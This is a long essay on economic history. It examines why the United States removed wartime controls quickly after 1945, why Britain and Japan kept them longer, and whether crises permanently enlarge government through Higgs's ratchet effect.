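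Measured output combines tanks and toasters by price, but wartime prices were a poor guide to value. The government was the main buyer of tanks and also controlled the supply of steel used to make them, so their price did not reflect what anyone would have paid in an open market. Bohanon gives the example of a factory that sells the government $10 million of munitions in 1944 and sells the public a million toasters for $8 million in 1947. Its measured output falls by a fifth, although its workers may be working just as hard.

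Estimates of the change in output between 1945 and 1946 therefore depend heavily on how the statistician treats war production. Higgs compares several, all adjusted for inflation:

| Estimate | Change, 1945–46 |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department, as of 1990 | −19% |
| Commerce Department, as of 1975 | −12% |
| John Kendrick | −9% |
| Simon Kuznets, with lower munitions prices and without soldiers' pay and keep | +8% |
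| Kuznets, counting military spending only where it added to capital | +17% |
| Leaving out all military spending | +27% |

Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounting, did not think the last two approaches suited a war for national survival, when winning was one of the purposes of production. Higgs replies that defense is a cost of keeping a society going, like maintenance on a building, and that needing more of it does not make the society more prosperous. His approach is more useful for judging how well people lived, but it cannot establish how much the wartime economy could produce.

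That dispute matters less for whether the private economy could take the workers back, because private output and civilian employment both rose. The official figures probably understate the growth in private output, because they rely on a price index that overstates inflation after the price ceilings ended. The index rose 21.8 percent between 1945 and 1947. If prices rose only 10 percent, as Higgs thinks plausible, private output grew by 44.5 percent over those two years instead of 33.8 percent.

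### Savings, confidence and wages

The usual explanation for the boom is that households saved heavily during the war, when there was little to buy, and spent the money afterwards. They saved about a quarter of their disposable income in 1943 and 1944, compared with about 5 percent in good prewar years.

Higgs objects that households never ran down their wartime savings. Cash and deposits rose from $151.1 billion in November 1945 to $168.5 billion in December 1947, and individuals' holdings of government debt also rose slightly. Consumers spent more because their incomes rose and they saved less of what they earned. The saving rate dropped from 19.7 percent in 1945 to 4.3 percent in 1947.

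The total amount of money is weak evidence on this point, because whatever one person spends ends up in someone else's account. Higgs accepts this but adds that money circulated more slowly after the war than during it. But he measures circulation by dividing national output by the total amount of money, so the collapse in government purchases could have lowered that measure even if households were spending faster.

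Sapir suggests a better version of the savings explanation, in which people with money in the bank felt free to spend more of their current pay. A survey of about 3,000 households early in 1946 found that families generally did not intend to use their savings for cars or refrigerators, but it included no question about whether having savings made them more willing to spend from income. On Sapir's account, wartime saving could have supported the boom even while bank balances kept growing, although nobody has direct evidence of how large the effect was.

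Higgs attributes the economy's adjustment mainly to investors' renewed confidence. He argues that in the late 1930s they feared the New Deal would take away the returns on new investment. By the end of the war, Roosevelt was dead, officials friendlier to business had gained influence, and controls were disappearing quickly, so investors again trusted that their property was reasonably safe. Private investment rose from $10.6 billion in 1945 to $30.6 billion in 1946. In a Fortune poll of May 1944, 51.2 percent of executives expected their company to do better after the war than before it, and 8.5 percent expected it to do worse.

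The dates do not fit this argument very well. Roosevelt was alive in May 1944 and won another term that November, so his death cannot explain the executives' optimism. Higgs also cites the Republican victory in the November 1946 congressional elections and the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted unions, but investment had already nearly tripled in 1946. Executives had simpler reasons to invest. Sapir reports that they had large unfilled orders, and Congress had repealed the wartime excess profits tax. The political outlook had also seemed good for business after the First World War, yet a depression began in 1920, which Higgs blames on the Federal Reserve. Confidence in property rights may well have helped in 1946, but its effect is hard to separate from that of expected sales.

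In *Out of Work*, Vedder and Gallaway offer a third explanation, based on the cost of labor. If prices and output per worker rise faster than pay, workers become cheaper relative to what they produce, and firms hire more of them. Vedder and Gallaway calculate that wages, adjusted for prices and output per worker, fell after the war. Workers seem to have expected lower pay, which may have made them readier to take the jobs on offer. In a national poll of June 1945, 63 percent of people expected wages to be lower after the war and 5 percent expected them to be higher.

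An essay on Econlib (2010) argues that the fall in real wages looks small enough to be measurement error. It adds that in ordinary macroeconomic theory real wages fall when prices rise, so the fall may not be a separate explanation. Higgs objects that the calculation compares wartime output with peacetime output, and that the wartime figures are not reliable enough for that comparison.

### Exports and veterans' benefits

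Foreign demand also supported employment. Taylor, Basu and McLean (2011), in *Net Exports and the Avoidance of High Unemployment During Reconversion, 1945–1947*, found that net exports were nearly 4 percent of GDP in 1946 and 1947. Their input-output analysis counted the labor needed to make both the exported goods and their components. By this method, the surplus directly accounted for 1.33 million jobs in 1946 and 1.97 million in 1947, or close to half of the growth in private employment.

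The 1947 figure is only about an eighth of the 16.3 million rise in non-military employment. The two comparisons probably differ so much because most munitions workers already had private employers, so a worker who switched from making shells to making toasters did not add to private employment. It is also uncertain how many of the export jobs depended on foreign customers, since many goods were in short supply at home and Americans would presumably have bought some of the exports.

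The GI Bill kept some veterans out of the job market by paying for their education. About 800,000 were enrolled as students in September 1946, or roughly 8 percent of former soldiers by Bohanon's account. Higgs calculates that if all of them had been unemployed instead, the unemployment rate would have been only 1.4 percentage points higher. The law also offered unemployed veterans $20 a week for up to 52 weeks, which probably raised measured unemployment by making it easier to wait for a better job.

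Higgs's calculation covers only the effect on the number of job seekers. Government payments also gave veterans money to spend, and those payments were larger per man than military pay had been. Sapir thinks veterans and their families were perhaps the freest spenders in the country, since they needed clothes and furniture and wanted to enjoy themselves. Veterans' benefits may have done more for employment by increasing spending than by keeping veterans in college and out of the job market.

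Together, the students and the people in export jobs numbered fewer than three million, so most of the adjustment must have depended on American customers and investors. The evidence does not show how much was due to wartime savings and how much to business confidence, and each probably strengthened the other. A manufacturer with a full order book had reason to build a new plant, and the workers who built it had wages to spend.

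### Firms that could take the work back

All of these explanations assume that businesses were ready to fill the orders and hire the workers. The War Production Board had decided whether a refrigerator maker could have steel, but it had not taken over his job of designing, making and selling refrigerators. When the board stopped allocating steel, he and his staff still knew how to do that work. They were a fallback, meaning the people, skills and institutions able to take back a function when a wartime arrangement ends.

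Financial markets had survived as well. Corporations raised $6.9 billion from stocks and bonds in 1946, more than in any year from 1935 to 1944. Firms could also sell government securities they had bought during the war, so they did not need an official to grant them capital before they could expand.

The factories were less ready for peace. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) explains that mass production of tanks and aircraft had relied overwhelmingly on machine tools built for one or a few purposes, most of which manufacturers scrapped when they returned to civilian production. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds that manufacturers' output per combined unit of labor and capital fell by 1.4 percent a year. Private industry was apparently less efficient after the war than before, but its managers and workers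 could still replace the tools and return to making their old products.

Sapir thinks that firms were also well into reconversion in 1944 and had probably gone further than the board's rules allowed. He suspects that they exaggerated how difficult it would be, as they had with conversion to war production. Even so, passenger car output was disappointing in the first year of peace, so an industry's survival through the war did not guarantee a quick recovery in every product.

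Surviving firms alone could not guarantee full employment. The United States had plenty of private firms in the 1930s, when millions of people could not find work. Firms also needed customers, and in 1946 they had more than they could supply. The firms' survival was probably necessary, but the American case alone cannot prove this, because no major industry had to start again without them. The Warsaw Pact countries, where the state had owned most industry for decades, later had much more difficult transitions from central planning. Their experience fits the argument but is only suggestive, because they differed from the United States in so many other ways.

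### Whether prosperity caused the reversal

The boom came too late to explain why the government began removing controls. The War Production Board revoked most of its orders in August 1945, when government economists were predicting that millions would be unemployed. Officials also released soldiers without waiting for jobs to become available. Sapir recalls that the forecasters took for granted that the government would not keep the forces large just to hold unemployment down.

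Fear of a depression may have hastened decontrol. Some critics argued that the gloomy forecasts had persuaded the administration to cut taxes too much and control prices and wages too loosely. Sapir doubts that economists had so much direct influence, but he agrees that their predictions of weak demand made it harder for them to argue against removing controls quickly.

Low unemployment probably mattered more in keeping the controls from coming back. Congress was not facing a depression when it narrowed the allocation powers and let the draft expire in March 1947. Had unemployment reached eight million, the government would have faced strong pressure to intervene again. The summer of 1946 suggests that it would have done so, since prices jumped after price control lapsed, and Congress and Truman restored it within 25 days.

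A government facing a slump has more reason to spend money and employ people on public works than to ration steel. Postwar unemployment would therefore probably have increased the scale of government activity without necessarily restoring wartime control over what firms could make.

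## Why Britain and Japan kept controls longer

Britain also moved its munitions workers into civilian jobs quickly. The number of people making supplies for its forces fell from 5,233,000 in mid-1943 to under 500,000 by November 1946, according to *The Demobilisation of Industry*, a chapter of the official history of British war production. The government had meant to reduce production gradually, to avoid the unemployment that followed the sudden stop in 1918, but the Ministry of Supply began cancelling contracts by telegram on 15 August 1945. The supply departments were often pressed to keep making unwanted munitions until other work appeared, but the government never allowed it.

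British factories stopped war production within about 15 months of victory, while ministers still decided who could have steel and timber. Britain had won the war, released its soldiers and avoided mass unemployment, but together these were evidently not enough to end economic controls.

### New purposes for old powers

Britain's wartime Emergency Powers Acts would expire unless Parliament extended them every year. Renewal had been a formality. Lord Jowitt, the Lord Chancellor, told the House of Lords in October 1945 that there had never been "the slightest doubt" about it, and he could not recall a vote against it (Hansard 1945). The Acts were due to lapse on 24 February 1946.

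The Labour government, which had won the general election in July, let them lapse but asked for a new law to replace much of what they covered. James Chuter Ede, the Home Secretary, told the Commons that ministers had already cut the number of Defence Regulations from 687 to 460 (Hansard 1945). He accepted that Parliament had granted the economic powers for war and that using them in peace required fresh authority. The government therefore chose to legislate, whereas Julius Krug had treated a similar legal difficulty with the War Production Board's powers that summer as a reason to stop.

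The Supplies and Services (Transitional Powers) Act became law in December 1945. It let ministers apply existing regulations on supplies, shipping and building to new purposes, such as keeping prices fair and returning industry to peacetime work. They could make new regulations only to control prices. Either House could annul an order within 40 days, including the detailed orders that departments issued under each regulation, which Parliament had not been able to annul during the war.

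The parties mainly disagreed about how long the Act should last. The wartime coalition had drafted a similar bill in May 1945 with a term of two years, but Labour wanted five. Jowitt said openly that this was because renewal would need the consent of the Lords, where Conservatives outnumbered Labour by about four to one. He also argued that nobody could run a system of controls that might end in a few months. Lord Woolton replied that the Conservatives would not support "the immediate removal of controls" either.

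An expiry clause restrains a government only if the people who must vote on renewal might plausibly refuse. Such a clause helped to weaken American price control in 1946 because Truman and Congress could not agree on a renewal. In Britain, Labour had a majority of nearly two to one in the Commons and used it to secure a five-year term for its powers, which delayed its opponents' chance to refuse renewal.

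### Bread, bonfires and Korea

Some of Britain's peacetime controls were new. The government did not ration bread during the war but began to in July 1946, after American Lend-Lease supplies had ended and rain had ruined crops. John Strachey, the Minister of Food, called the scheme insurance against uncertain harvests when stocks were dangerously low (The Press, *Commons Vote on Bread Ration*, 1946). Rationing did not reduce consumption much. Flour deliveries per person were 6 percent lower in the year to June 1948 than in the year before rationing began (Hansard 1948). Strachey ended the scheme in July 1948.

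In August 1947, during a severe economic crisis, Parliament let ministers use the 1945 Act for more purposes. That October the government restricted how people could take new jobs and revived its power to direct workers into essential industries, though it seldom used this power.

Harold Wilson, President of the Board of Trade, announced a "bonfire of controls" in November 1948 and another the following spring. By Irving's account, the two ended the need for about a million licences and lifted restrictions on almost 130 categories of material. They also removed 1,300 jobs. An examiner had found that the Board was issuing 125,000 licences a year for vacuum flasks, which involved 131 staff and cost more than £10,000, without achieving any of the scheme's aims. Even so, the Ministry of Agriculture delayed the scheme's abolition for six months while officials devised a substitute. Voluntary agreements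 replaced many of the other rules that Wilson abolished.

The share of raw materials under control fell from two-thirds to half by 1950. After the Korean War began, the British government halted relaxation in July 1950, and controls again covered two-thirds of raw materials before decontrol resumed in earnest in 1953. Identity cards, introduced in 1939, lasted until February 1952. Clothes rationing had ended in 1949 and petrol rationing in 1950, but sugar and sweets were rationed until 1953 (Nuremberg Media 2021, *UK Introduces Bread Rationing Cards*). Meat was the last food to become freely available, in July 1954.

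Britain kept conscription even longer. The National Service Act of 1947 provided for it in peacetime, and the government called up the last conscripts in 1960. The United States let its draft lapse for about a year and then restored it, so the two countries differed less over conscription than over rationing.

### Shortages and overseas commitments

Shortage is the most obvious explanation for the British delay. Britain had to import food and raw materials and needed exports to pay for them. Jowitt told the Lords that the shortage of raw materials was closely tied to the shortage of dollars. A country in that position may want to restrict what people buy from abroad until its exports recover. American consumers also faced empty shelves in 1946, but the United States did not need to earn foreign currency to feed them.

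A meat shortage in the autumn of 1946 led Truman to drop price ceilings, while shortages in Britain were an argument for keeping rationing. One likely reason for the difference is that the United States had stopped rationing meat but kept a ceiling on its price, so meat went to whoever reached the shop first. British families had a ration as well as a controlled price. The British government also controlled imports, which would have left fewer sellers able to put pressure on it by withholding food.

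Government policy also contributed to Britain's dollar shortage. The Social History Portal's review of *Austerity in Britain*, Ina Zweiniger-Bargielowska's history of rationing, cites the cost of occupying Palestine, Greece and Germany, the flow of money to South Africa and Australia in 1947, and continued tobacco imports. The reviewer concludes that rationing was necessary because the government preferred tobacco and world-power status to a wider choice of food.

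That goes a little far, since a government could hardly have withdrawn from Germany in 1945 to buy more food. Still, the coalition's 1944 White Paper on employment, which Ede quoted, had already warned that large armed forces might prolong shortages. Ede hoped that Japan's defeat had removed this danger, but Britain kept conscripting men who could have been making exports, and it stationed many of them where they cost foreign currency.

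Shortages explain the rationing of imported food better than they explain the licensing of vacuum flasks. Many industrial controls survived because nobody could predict what would happen without them. In 1947 the government's economists advised that one or two strategic controls might be enough in theory, but that in practice the government would have to keep many others as "insurances". The controls also didn't always work together. In January and February 1947 the Ministry of Supply licensed the production of 309,000 electric fires, but the Board of Trade allocated no materials to make them.

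### Planning and the firms that liked control

Labour believed in economic planning, and its opponents blamed rationing on socialism. The party's demand for five years instead of two shows that its beliefs made some difference. In 1950 Herbert Morrison, one of its most senior ministers, proposed a permanent law on economic controls. The draft that reached the Cabinet that July relied on the restrictions already in force, and Morrison conceded that critics could call it a transitional measure "under the cloak" of a permanent one. The government eventually abandoned the proposal.

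Irving doubts that the controls amounted to much of a plan. Most restricted what firms could do, but did little to make anyone produce what the government wanted. The committee that was supposed to steer investment estimated in 1953 that almost 38 percent of investment was still unsupervised. Wilson, a Labour minister, pressed his own department to remove controls faster.

The Conservative record is also evidence against the view that Britain kept controls because of socialism. Conservative ministers had sponsored the original 1945 bill. The party's 1947 *Industrial Charter* complained that controls "breed like rabbits" but accepted that some would have to stay. After returning to power in October 1951, the Conservatives froze most new building other than houses, brought back steel licensing, and took nearly three years to end food rationing. If they had won in 1945, they might have removed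 controls faster than Labour did, but probably not as fast as the United States did.

British industry put less pressure on the government to end controls than American industry did. Lawrence Merriam, the examiner who investigated the vacuum flasks, was "appalled to find out how much industry likes control". The Board of Trade based many production quotas on firms' prewar output, which kept newcomers out, and set maximum prices high enough to guarantee even the least efficient firm a profit. Many established companies lobbied Wilson to keep the system. The large American car makers had wanted the opposite, but in both countries established firms seem to have favored whatever protected them from smaller or newer competitors.

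### Fair shares and the voters

The British public accepted rationing partly because it seemed fair. Ministers in both parties defended it as "fair shares", meaning that scarce goods should not go to whoever could pay most. MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46* reproduces a wartime survey of 2,944 people on which food schemes they wanted to keep after the war. In that survey, 48.7 percent wanted to keep rationing and 35.5 percent did not. Price control was far more popular, with 82 percent for keeping it and 3.8 percent against.

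Like the British public, most Americans wanted to keep price control in 1945, yet the two countries ended up with very different policies. Public support may have made it easier for British ministers to keep controls, but it was not enough to preserve them in the United States.

Jowitt claimed that the 1945 election had settled the matter, because voters had made clear their "horror" of decontrol on the model of 1918. The evidence Irving collects does not support this claim. Mass Observation, a social research organization, found that only 3 percent of its sample in Fulham, London, had voted Labour because of the party's stance on controls. Only 5 percent counted controls among the most important issues. From 1948, British Gallup polls regularly found that a majority thought some, but not all, controls on trade and industry were necessary. When another survey in early 1950 let people raise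 their own complaints, 5 percent said the government had controlled business for too long.

Those surveys dealt mainly with industrial controls, which most people never encountered. Rationing was harder to ignore, and by 1950 the parties publicly disagreed about it. Labour issued a poster showing a hand holding a ration book, with the slogan "A fair share at a fair price" (People's History Museum, *Labour sees that you get these*). The Conservatives called for an end to rationing in their manifesto and blamed it on socialist incompetence, according to Bodleian Libraries' *On this day in 1954* (2011).

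Labour narrowly won the 1950 election and lost the next one in 1951, although it received more votes than the Conservatives that year. Neither result was a clear verdict on rationing. Discontent with austerity helped the Conservatives recover, but much of the electorate still voted for the party that had kept rationing.

### Japan's controls under American occupation

Japan was in a far worse position than Britain. Its output in the 1946 fiscal year, adjusted for inflation, was 52.9 percent of the 1938 level, and its import volume was 13.1 percent of the prewar level. The government responded by renewing price controls in March 1946 and the allocation of materials that October, as Okazaki (2026) describes in *Recovery and Transition of the Japanese Economy after World War II*. A new Economic Stabilization Board drew up quarterly plans that divided each commodity among the occupying forces,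 exporters, ministries and industries. A state bank lent money to cover firms' losses, and the loans added to inflation because the central bank bought the state bank's bonds.

The United States, which ran the occupation, at first supported these arrangements. In 1948 it began to press for stable prices, and at the end of the year it insisted on a return to markets. It sent Joseph Dodge to Japan as a financial adviser in February 1949. On his instructions, the Japanese government budgeted for a surplus, stopped new loans from the state bank and fixed a single exchange rate of 360 yen to the dollar. These measures reduced demand so sharply that unsold coal piled up. The government abolished most price and allocation controls from April, and those on coal in September.

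Dodge made the controls unnecessary by cutting Japanese demand until it no longer exceeded supply, rather than waiting for production to catch up. Other governments could in principle have done the same, though it would have hurt them politically. Some Japanese coal companies complained that their government had broken its promises. The Fukuoka branch of the Bank of Japan reported that petitions were useless and that there was "no other choice".

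Okazaki uses coal mining to examine how decontrol affected productivity. For a time, a state company had bought each mine's coal at a price that covered that mine's costs, so no mine had a reason to cut them. The company then switched to paying the average cost in each region. If that average was 1,000 yen a ton, a mine with costs of 1,200 yen would lose money and have to improve. There would be less pressure to cut costs at a mine that produced coal for 800 yen, because it was already profitable and any savings would help lower the next official price.

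Okazaki followed 179 mines from 1946 to 1951 and split them at the median of output per worker in 1946. Productivity rose throughout at the less productive mines. At the more productive ones it stagnated until 1948 and then began to grow. In 1948 the government tried to reward efficiency within the system of controls, for example by giving more steel and timber to mines with better results, but he found no significant effect. The return to markets in 1949 had a significant effect, but only at the mines that had started out more productive. Their annual productivity growth rose by 20 to 30 percentage points relative to the other mines between 1947 and 1949–51.

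His explanation is plausible, but 1947 is an awkward baseline. A mine that did unusually well in 1946 would probably have slipped back in 1947 under any policy, which would make its later growth look better. He estimates that the more productive mines grew about 25 points more slowly than the others in 1947 and at roughly the same rate from 1949. Either recovery from a distorted price system or a return to normal after a lucky year would produce this pattern. All the mines also lost their controls at the same time, just as Dodge was cutting off cheap credit, so there is no group of controlled mines to compare them with.

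The study is better evidence of the harm controls do than of why governments remove them, because the United States forced the decision to remove them. A year later, the United States had the opposite influence in Britain. During the Korean War, British officials suggested privately that the government was keeping controls for political reasons, because Washington judged an ally's defense effort partly by how many controls it imposed.

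### The War Industries Board in 1918

The fastest removal of controls followed the First World War. The War Industries Board, which had coordinated American production, closed at the end of 1918, less than two months after the armistice. President Woodrow Wilson had done almost nothing to prepare for this. In October 1917 he rejected a proposal for a committee on postwar questions, and in July 1918 he said little could be done while the country was concentrating on other things.

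Bernard Baruch, the financier who chaired the board, wanted to "turn industry absolutely free". Flamm quotes his reasons in *Price Controls, Politics, and the Perils of Policy by Analogy*: the wartime spirit of cooperation, the government's enormous purchasing power, the support of public opinion and the board's "scant legal authority" had all gone.

Baruch had much less power to give up than Krug or the British ministers in 1945. His board had depended heavily on firms being willing to cooperate and on the government being their largest customer, and both would have faded after the armistice whatever he decided. The board's quick closure is therefore weak evidence that governments readily give up strong legal powers.

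Britain removed most of its controls soon after 1918, "in the sacred name of liberty", as Jowitt put it, but kept them longer after 1945. By then it was severely short of dollars, and its politicians remembered the slump that had followed the earlier decontrol. Ede told the Commons that his constituency had suffered cruelly from it. American officials had drawn similar lessons and so wanted to keep price ceilings, but could not, so memory alone cannot explain why Britain kept its controls for so long.

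### Four cases and too many conditions

| | Won the war | Severe shortage of imports | Officials in charge wanted early removal | When the main controls ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1918 | Yes | No | Yes | Within two months |
| United States, 1945 | Yes | No | Production, yes; prices, no | Production, mostly within weeks; prices, after 15 months |
| Britain, 1945 | Yes | Yes | No | Industry, gradually from 1948; food, in 1954 |
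| Japan, 1945 | No | Yes | Only after American pressure | April to September 1949 |

Victory was neither necessary nor sufficient for early decontrol. Britain won and kept its controls, while Japan lost and had abolished most of its own five years before Britain stopped rationing meat. American price control ended even though the president wanted to keep it, so controls do not always last as long as the officials in charge want.

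The cases are much less useful for ranking the remaining conditions. The two countries with severe import shortages, Britain and Japan, kept their controls for years, while the United States, which had no such shortage, did not. But the shortages also gave British and Japanese officials a reason to want controls, and four cases are too few to separate that effect from the shortages' direct effect. The Japanese case comes closest to separating them, because controls there ended when American policy changed, while the country was still poor. Even that evidence depends on an occupying power that could overrule the government, and neither Britain nor the United States had one.

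## What was not reversed, and the ratchet effect

A government can end its wartime controls and still remain permanently larger than it was before the war. Robert Higgs, who credited renewed business confidence for the success of American reconversion, is better known for arguing that this usually happens. He described this pattern, called the ratchet effect, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which covers the two world wars and the Great Depression.

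### Five stages and four conditions

Higgs divides an episode into five stages. Government grows at its ordinary pace before the crisis, expands suddenly, stays large for a time, and retrenches once the crisis passes. It then grows at an ordinary pace again, but from a higher level. Coyne writes in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs* that the expansion happens because citizens call on the government to "do something", which they would do only if they already believed that such problems were the government's business.

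Higgs counts an episode as a ratchet only if it meets four conditions:

1. Government grows suddenly and by a large amount.
2. It later shrinks substantially.
3. After shrinking, it is still larger than it would have been if its growth before the crisis had simply continued.
4. It then grows fast enough to stay above that path indefinitely, or at least until the next crisis.

Suppose a government of size 100 is growing by 2 percent a year. Without a war, it would reach 117 after eight years. With a war, it rises to 300 and then shrinks to 150 by the eighth year, which meets the first three conditions. If it then grows by 2 percent a year again, it will stay 28 percent larger than it would have been without the war. If it grows by only 1 percent, the difference disappears after about 25 years, and the war's effect was temporary. The fourth condition depends on this later growth, so nobody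 could have checked it in 1947.

The second condition explains how Higgs could write both the strongest account of how far reconversion went and the best-known argument that crises permanently enlarge government. He holds that by the second half of 1947 the United States had returned to markets about as far as it ever would, but that the government never gave up some of its wartime powers. Both claims can be true because the first compares 1947 with the height of the war, while the second compares it with a hypothetical 1947 without the war. Higgs's model of the ratchet effect includes demobilization, so demobilization cannot refute it.

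His two explanations fit together less well. He thinks retrenchment stays incomplete largely because people's beliefs change. Under wartime controls they notice that elections still happen and churches stay open, so old warnings about government power seem exaggerated. Some also make good careers in the controlled economy. But his account of reconversion stresses businessmen who ran the controls, saw them as temporary and wanted to end them. If wartime experience made people more tolerant of controls, it apparently did not have that effect on the officials who mattered most in August 1945.

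### Costs that do not appear in a budget

Higgs calls growth in scale "big government" and growth in scope "Big Government". In principle a war requires only growth in scale, because a government could pay market prices for its soldiers and steel. He suspects that democratic governments use conscription and allocation instead because these hide part of the cost. If a man would have enlisted for $200 a month and the army drafts him for $50, he bears $150 of the cost himself. That amount never appears in the budget, so taxpayers do not object to it. Higgs concedes that a government fighting for survival might be unable to raise enough in taxes to pay market prices, which would give it another reason to use compulsion.

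Authority can also outlast the staff and money that once went with it. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 allowed the president to control dealings in gold and foreign exchange, and Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in March 1933 to close the country's banks. Counts of officials or spending in the 1920s would not have revealed this power. The Supreme Court's 1948 decision on rent control similarly left a precedent that later governments could cite long after the controls ended.

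Higgs thinks the ratchet has causes beyond bureaucrats protecting their jobs, because officials' self-interest cannot explain why judges began to read the Constitution differently.

### How much of the wartime rise was undone

A simple way to measure reversal is to divide the fall from the wartime peak by the rise that came before it. The American armed forces rose from 0.33 million in 1939 to 12.12 million in 1945, then fell to 1.58 million in 1947:

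(12.12 − 1.58) ÷ (12.12 − 0.33) = 10.54 ÷ 11.79 = 0.89

The government had undone about 89 percent of the rise, yet the forces were still nearly five times as large as before the war.

The table applies the same calculation to the federal budget, with figures from Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori (2016), in *The Political Economy of Redistribution in the U.S.*

| | Before | Peak | After | Rise undone |
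|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 0.33 million (1939) | 12.12 million (1945) | 1.58 million (1947) | 89% |
| Defense spending, share of GDP | 1.5% (1930s) | 43% (1944) | 6.8% (1948) | 87% |
| Federal revenue, share of GDP | 7.2% (1939) | 19.6% (1943) | 14.5–18% (postwar years) | 13–41% |
| Top income tax rate | 79% (1939) | 94% (1944–45) | 91% (1946) | 20% |
| Lowest income tax rate | 4% (1939) | 23% (1944–45) | 20% (1946) | 16% |

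The government gave up most of its soldiers but much less of its tax revenue. Part of the revenue went to service the war debt, so some of this difference was unavoidable.

The measure makes a huge mobilization look easier to reverse than a modest one. If the armed forces had peaked at 3 million and then fallen to the same 1.58 million, the measure would give only 53 percent, although the postwar army would have been just as large. The measure also compares 1947 with 1939, while Higgs's third condition requires comparing 1947 with what it would have been without the war. For the armed forces this makes little difference, because they would have had to grow by more than 20 percent a year from 1939 to reach 1.58 million by 1947 without the war.

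The federal government was also large by earlier standards in 1939. FEE, a foundation that promotes free markets, puts federal spending that year at 10 percent of national output, with 3.3 million people in emergency work-relief programs. Those programs closed during the war because private employers and the army needed the workers. A later crisis can therefore end programs that an earlier one created. Higgs's diagram doesn't show this because it covers a single episode.

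### What the government kept, moved and rebuilt

The government kept income-tax withholding, which Congress introduced in 1943. Employers deducted tax from each paycheck and sent it to the Treasury, so workers never received the money. The number of income taxpayers rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945, and the number of people filing returns rose from fewer than 15 million before the war to about 50 million after it. Beetsma and colleagues note that withholding made people less aware of how much they paid, which made high taxes easier to keep. Withholding is a good example of the concealment Higgs describes, although it hides only the cost of spending and does not itself widen the government's authority over the economy.

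The government had wider authority over atomic energy in 1947 than it had held over most industries during the war. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian commission took over the Army's atomic laboratories, factories and bombs on 1 January 1947. Many people saw this, with some justification, as a victory over military control. The act also made the government the owner of all fissionable material in the country and barred private firms from holding any, whereas the War Production Board had only decided who could buy steel.

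Truman closed the wartime Office of Strategic Services but transferred many of its people, and within two years the government had built a permanent successor around some of them. The State Department received the research analysts and the War Department received the spies. In January 1946 Truman set up a small Central Intelligence Group, which soon took over most of the War Department's share. Congress replaced the group with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947.

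Truman signed the National Security Act on 26 July 1947, one day after the date of the joint resolution that ended dozens of wartime powers. The act created the CIA and the National Security Council, made the air force a separate service and placed all the services under a secretary of defense. It also made a wartime arrangement permanent by giving the Joint Chiefs of Staff their first basis in statute. They had helped to run the whole war without one.

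Congress restored conscription in June 1948. The restart was easier because the government had kept an office to look after the old draft records. This time men remained subject to the draft until 1973.

The Korean War brought back much of the wartime expansion that had been reversed. The armed forces had about 1.5 million members when the war began in June 1950 and more than 3.6 million two years later. The Defense Production Act of September 1950 let the president set priorities, allocate materials and impose ceilings on prices and wages. The government had dismantled its production controls in 1945, but in 1951 officials were again dividing steel, copper and aluminum under a Controlled Materials Plan. They dropped the plan after the war, and the price and wage ceilings ended early in 1953, but Congress kept renewing the power to set priorities for decades.

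### Did small expert bodies survive best?

The government may have ended the wartime programs that were large, visible and costly, and kept those that were small and expert. An army of 12 million and household ration books were hard to overlook, and millions of people wanted to be rid of at least the army, while few voters knew what an intelligence analyst did.

Several cases do not fit this pattern. The atomic bomb project was secret and relied on experts, but it had cost about $2 billion and was one of the largest industrial undertakings of the war. Income tax withholding applied to tens of millions of people. Rent ceilings were highly visible, yet they outlasted nearly every other price control. The Office of Strategic Services and the Office of Censorship were both small compared with the Army and relied on specialists, but Truman closed them within a few weeks of each other.

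A better predictor is whether someone in government still had a use for the arrangement after the war. Censors had little to do in peacetime, so their office closed. The State Department could use research analysts, and the Treasury could use tax withholding whatever it was financing. Resistance to keeping an arrangement then depended on how much people felt its burden. Soldiers and their families felt the burden of a large army every day, while a worker hardly noticed the tax his employer deducted. One weakness of this rule is that it is easy to find a continuing use for anything that survived. It would be more convincing if someone had used it in 1945 to predict which agencies would close.

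Wartime expertise also made the reversal of 1945 easier to undo. Officials could rebuild the Controlled Materials Plan in 1951 partly because people who had run it six years earlier were still available. Those people no longer had an office or any authority, so a count of what survived the war would not have included them.

The most visible reversals may even have helped the government keep other powers. Coyne describes Higgs's argument that when a government drops some of its crisis measures, people worry less that emergencies threaten their freedom. Someone who had seen the soldiers come home and rationing end might have been less suspicious of the National Security Act. The argument is plausible but hard to check without polls that asked about both the reversals and the Act.

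### Tests with budget figures

Beetsma and colleagues looked for a ratchet in federal transfers, meaning payments such as pensions and veterans' benefits. They asked whether transfers rose more when defense spending fell than they had dropped when it grew. If the two changes were equal, transfers would return to their prewar level after a war.

Transfers rose when defense spending fell, but did not fall by as much when it rose. In a later replication of Beetsma and colleagues' basic test, a fall in defense spending of 10 percent of GDP was associated with a rise in transfers of about 1.1 percent of GDP. An equal rise in defense spending was associated with a fall in transfers of less than 0.3 percent of GDP, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Beetsma and colleagues estimate that the rise and fall of defense spending between 1940 and 1950 added almost 4 percent of GDP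 to transfers. They found a matching ratchet in taxes, which remained after they subtracted defense spending and the cost of the public debt.

But when they started the data in 1952, leaving out the Second World War, the ratchet disappeared. Their result therefore depends on one war, despite more than 70 years of data, and cannot establish that wars in general have this effect. They also report that Hugh Rockoff examined civilian spending around several American wars and found little sign of a ratchet.

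Much of the early increase came from veterans' benefits under the GI Bill, which were arguably a delayed cost of the war and faded as veterans finished their studies. But the ratchet remains when these benefits are excluded, and the changes to Social Security lasted longer. In 1950 Congress raised the average retired worker's monthly benefit from $26 to about $44 and brought some 10 million more people into the program. By 1960, Social Security spending was higher by slightly over 2 percent of GDP than it would have been if the 1941 law had stayed in force as the population aged. That estimate makes the strong assumption that all the new legislation resulted from the Second World War or Korea, although Truman had made the program an issue in the 1948 election.

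Their explanation depends on which tax rates continue if Congress does nothing. Taxes were low in the 1930s, and the relatively wealthy legislators who controlled the agenda could keep them low by refusing to bring forward more generous bills. The war then raised taxes. Suppose it left them at 18 percent of national income when defense needed only 7. A legislator who wanted 9 percent could no longer succeed by blocking bills, because taxes would stay at 18. He needed the votes of people with average incomes, so he might offer them a cut to 15 percent, with most of the revenue left after defense going to benefits. Unlike the price control law of 1946, tax rates continued without a new vote, which weakened the people who wanted low taxes.

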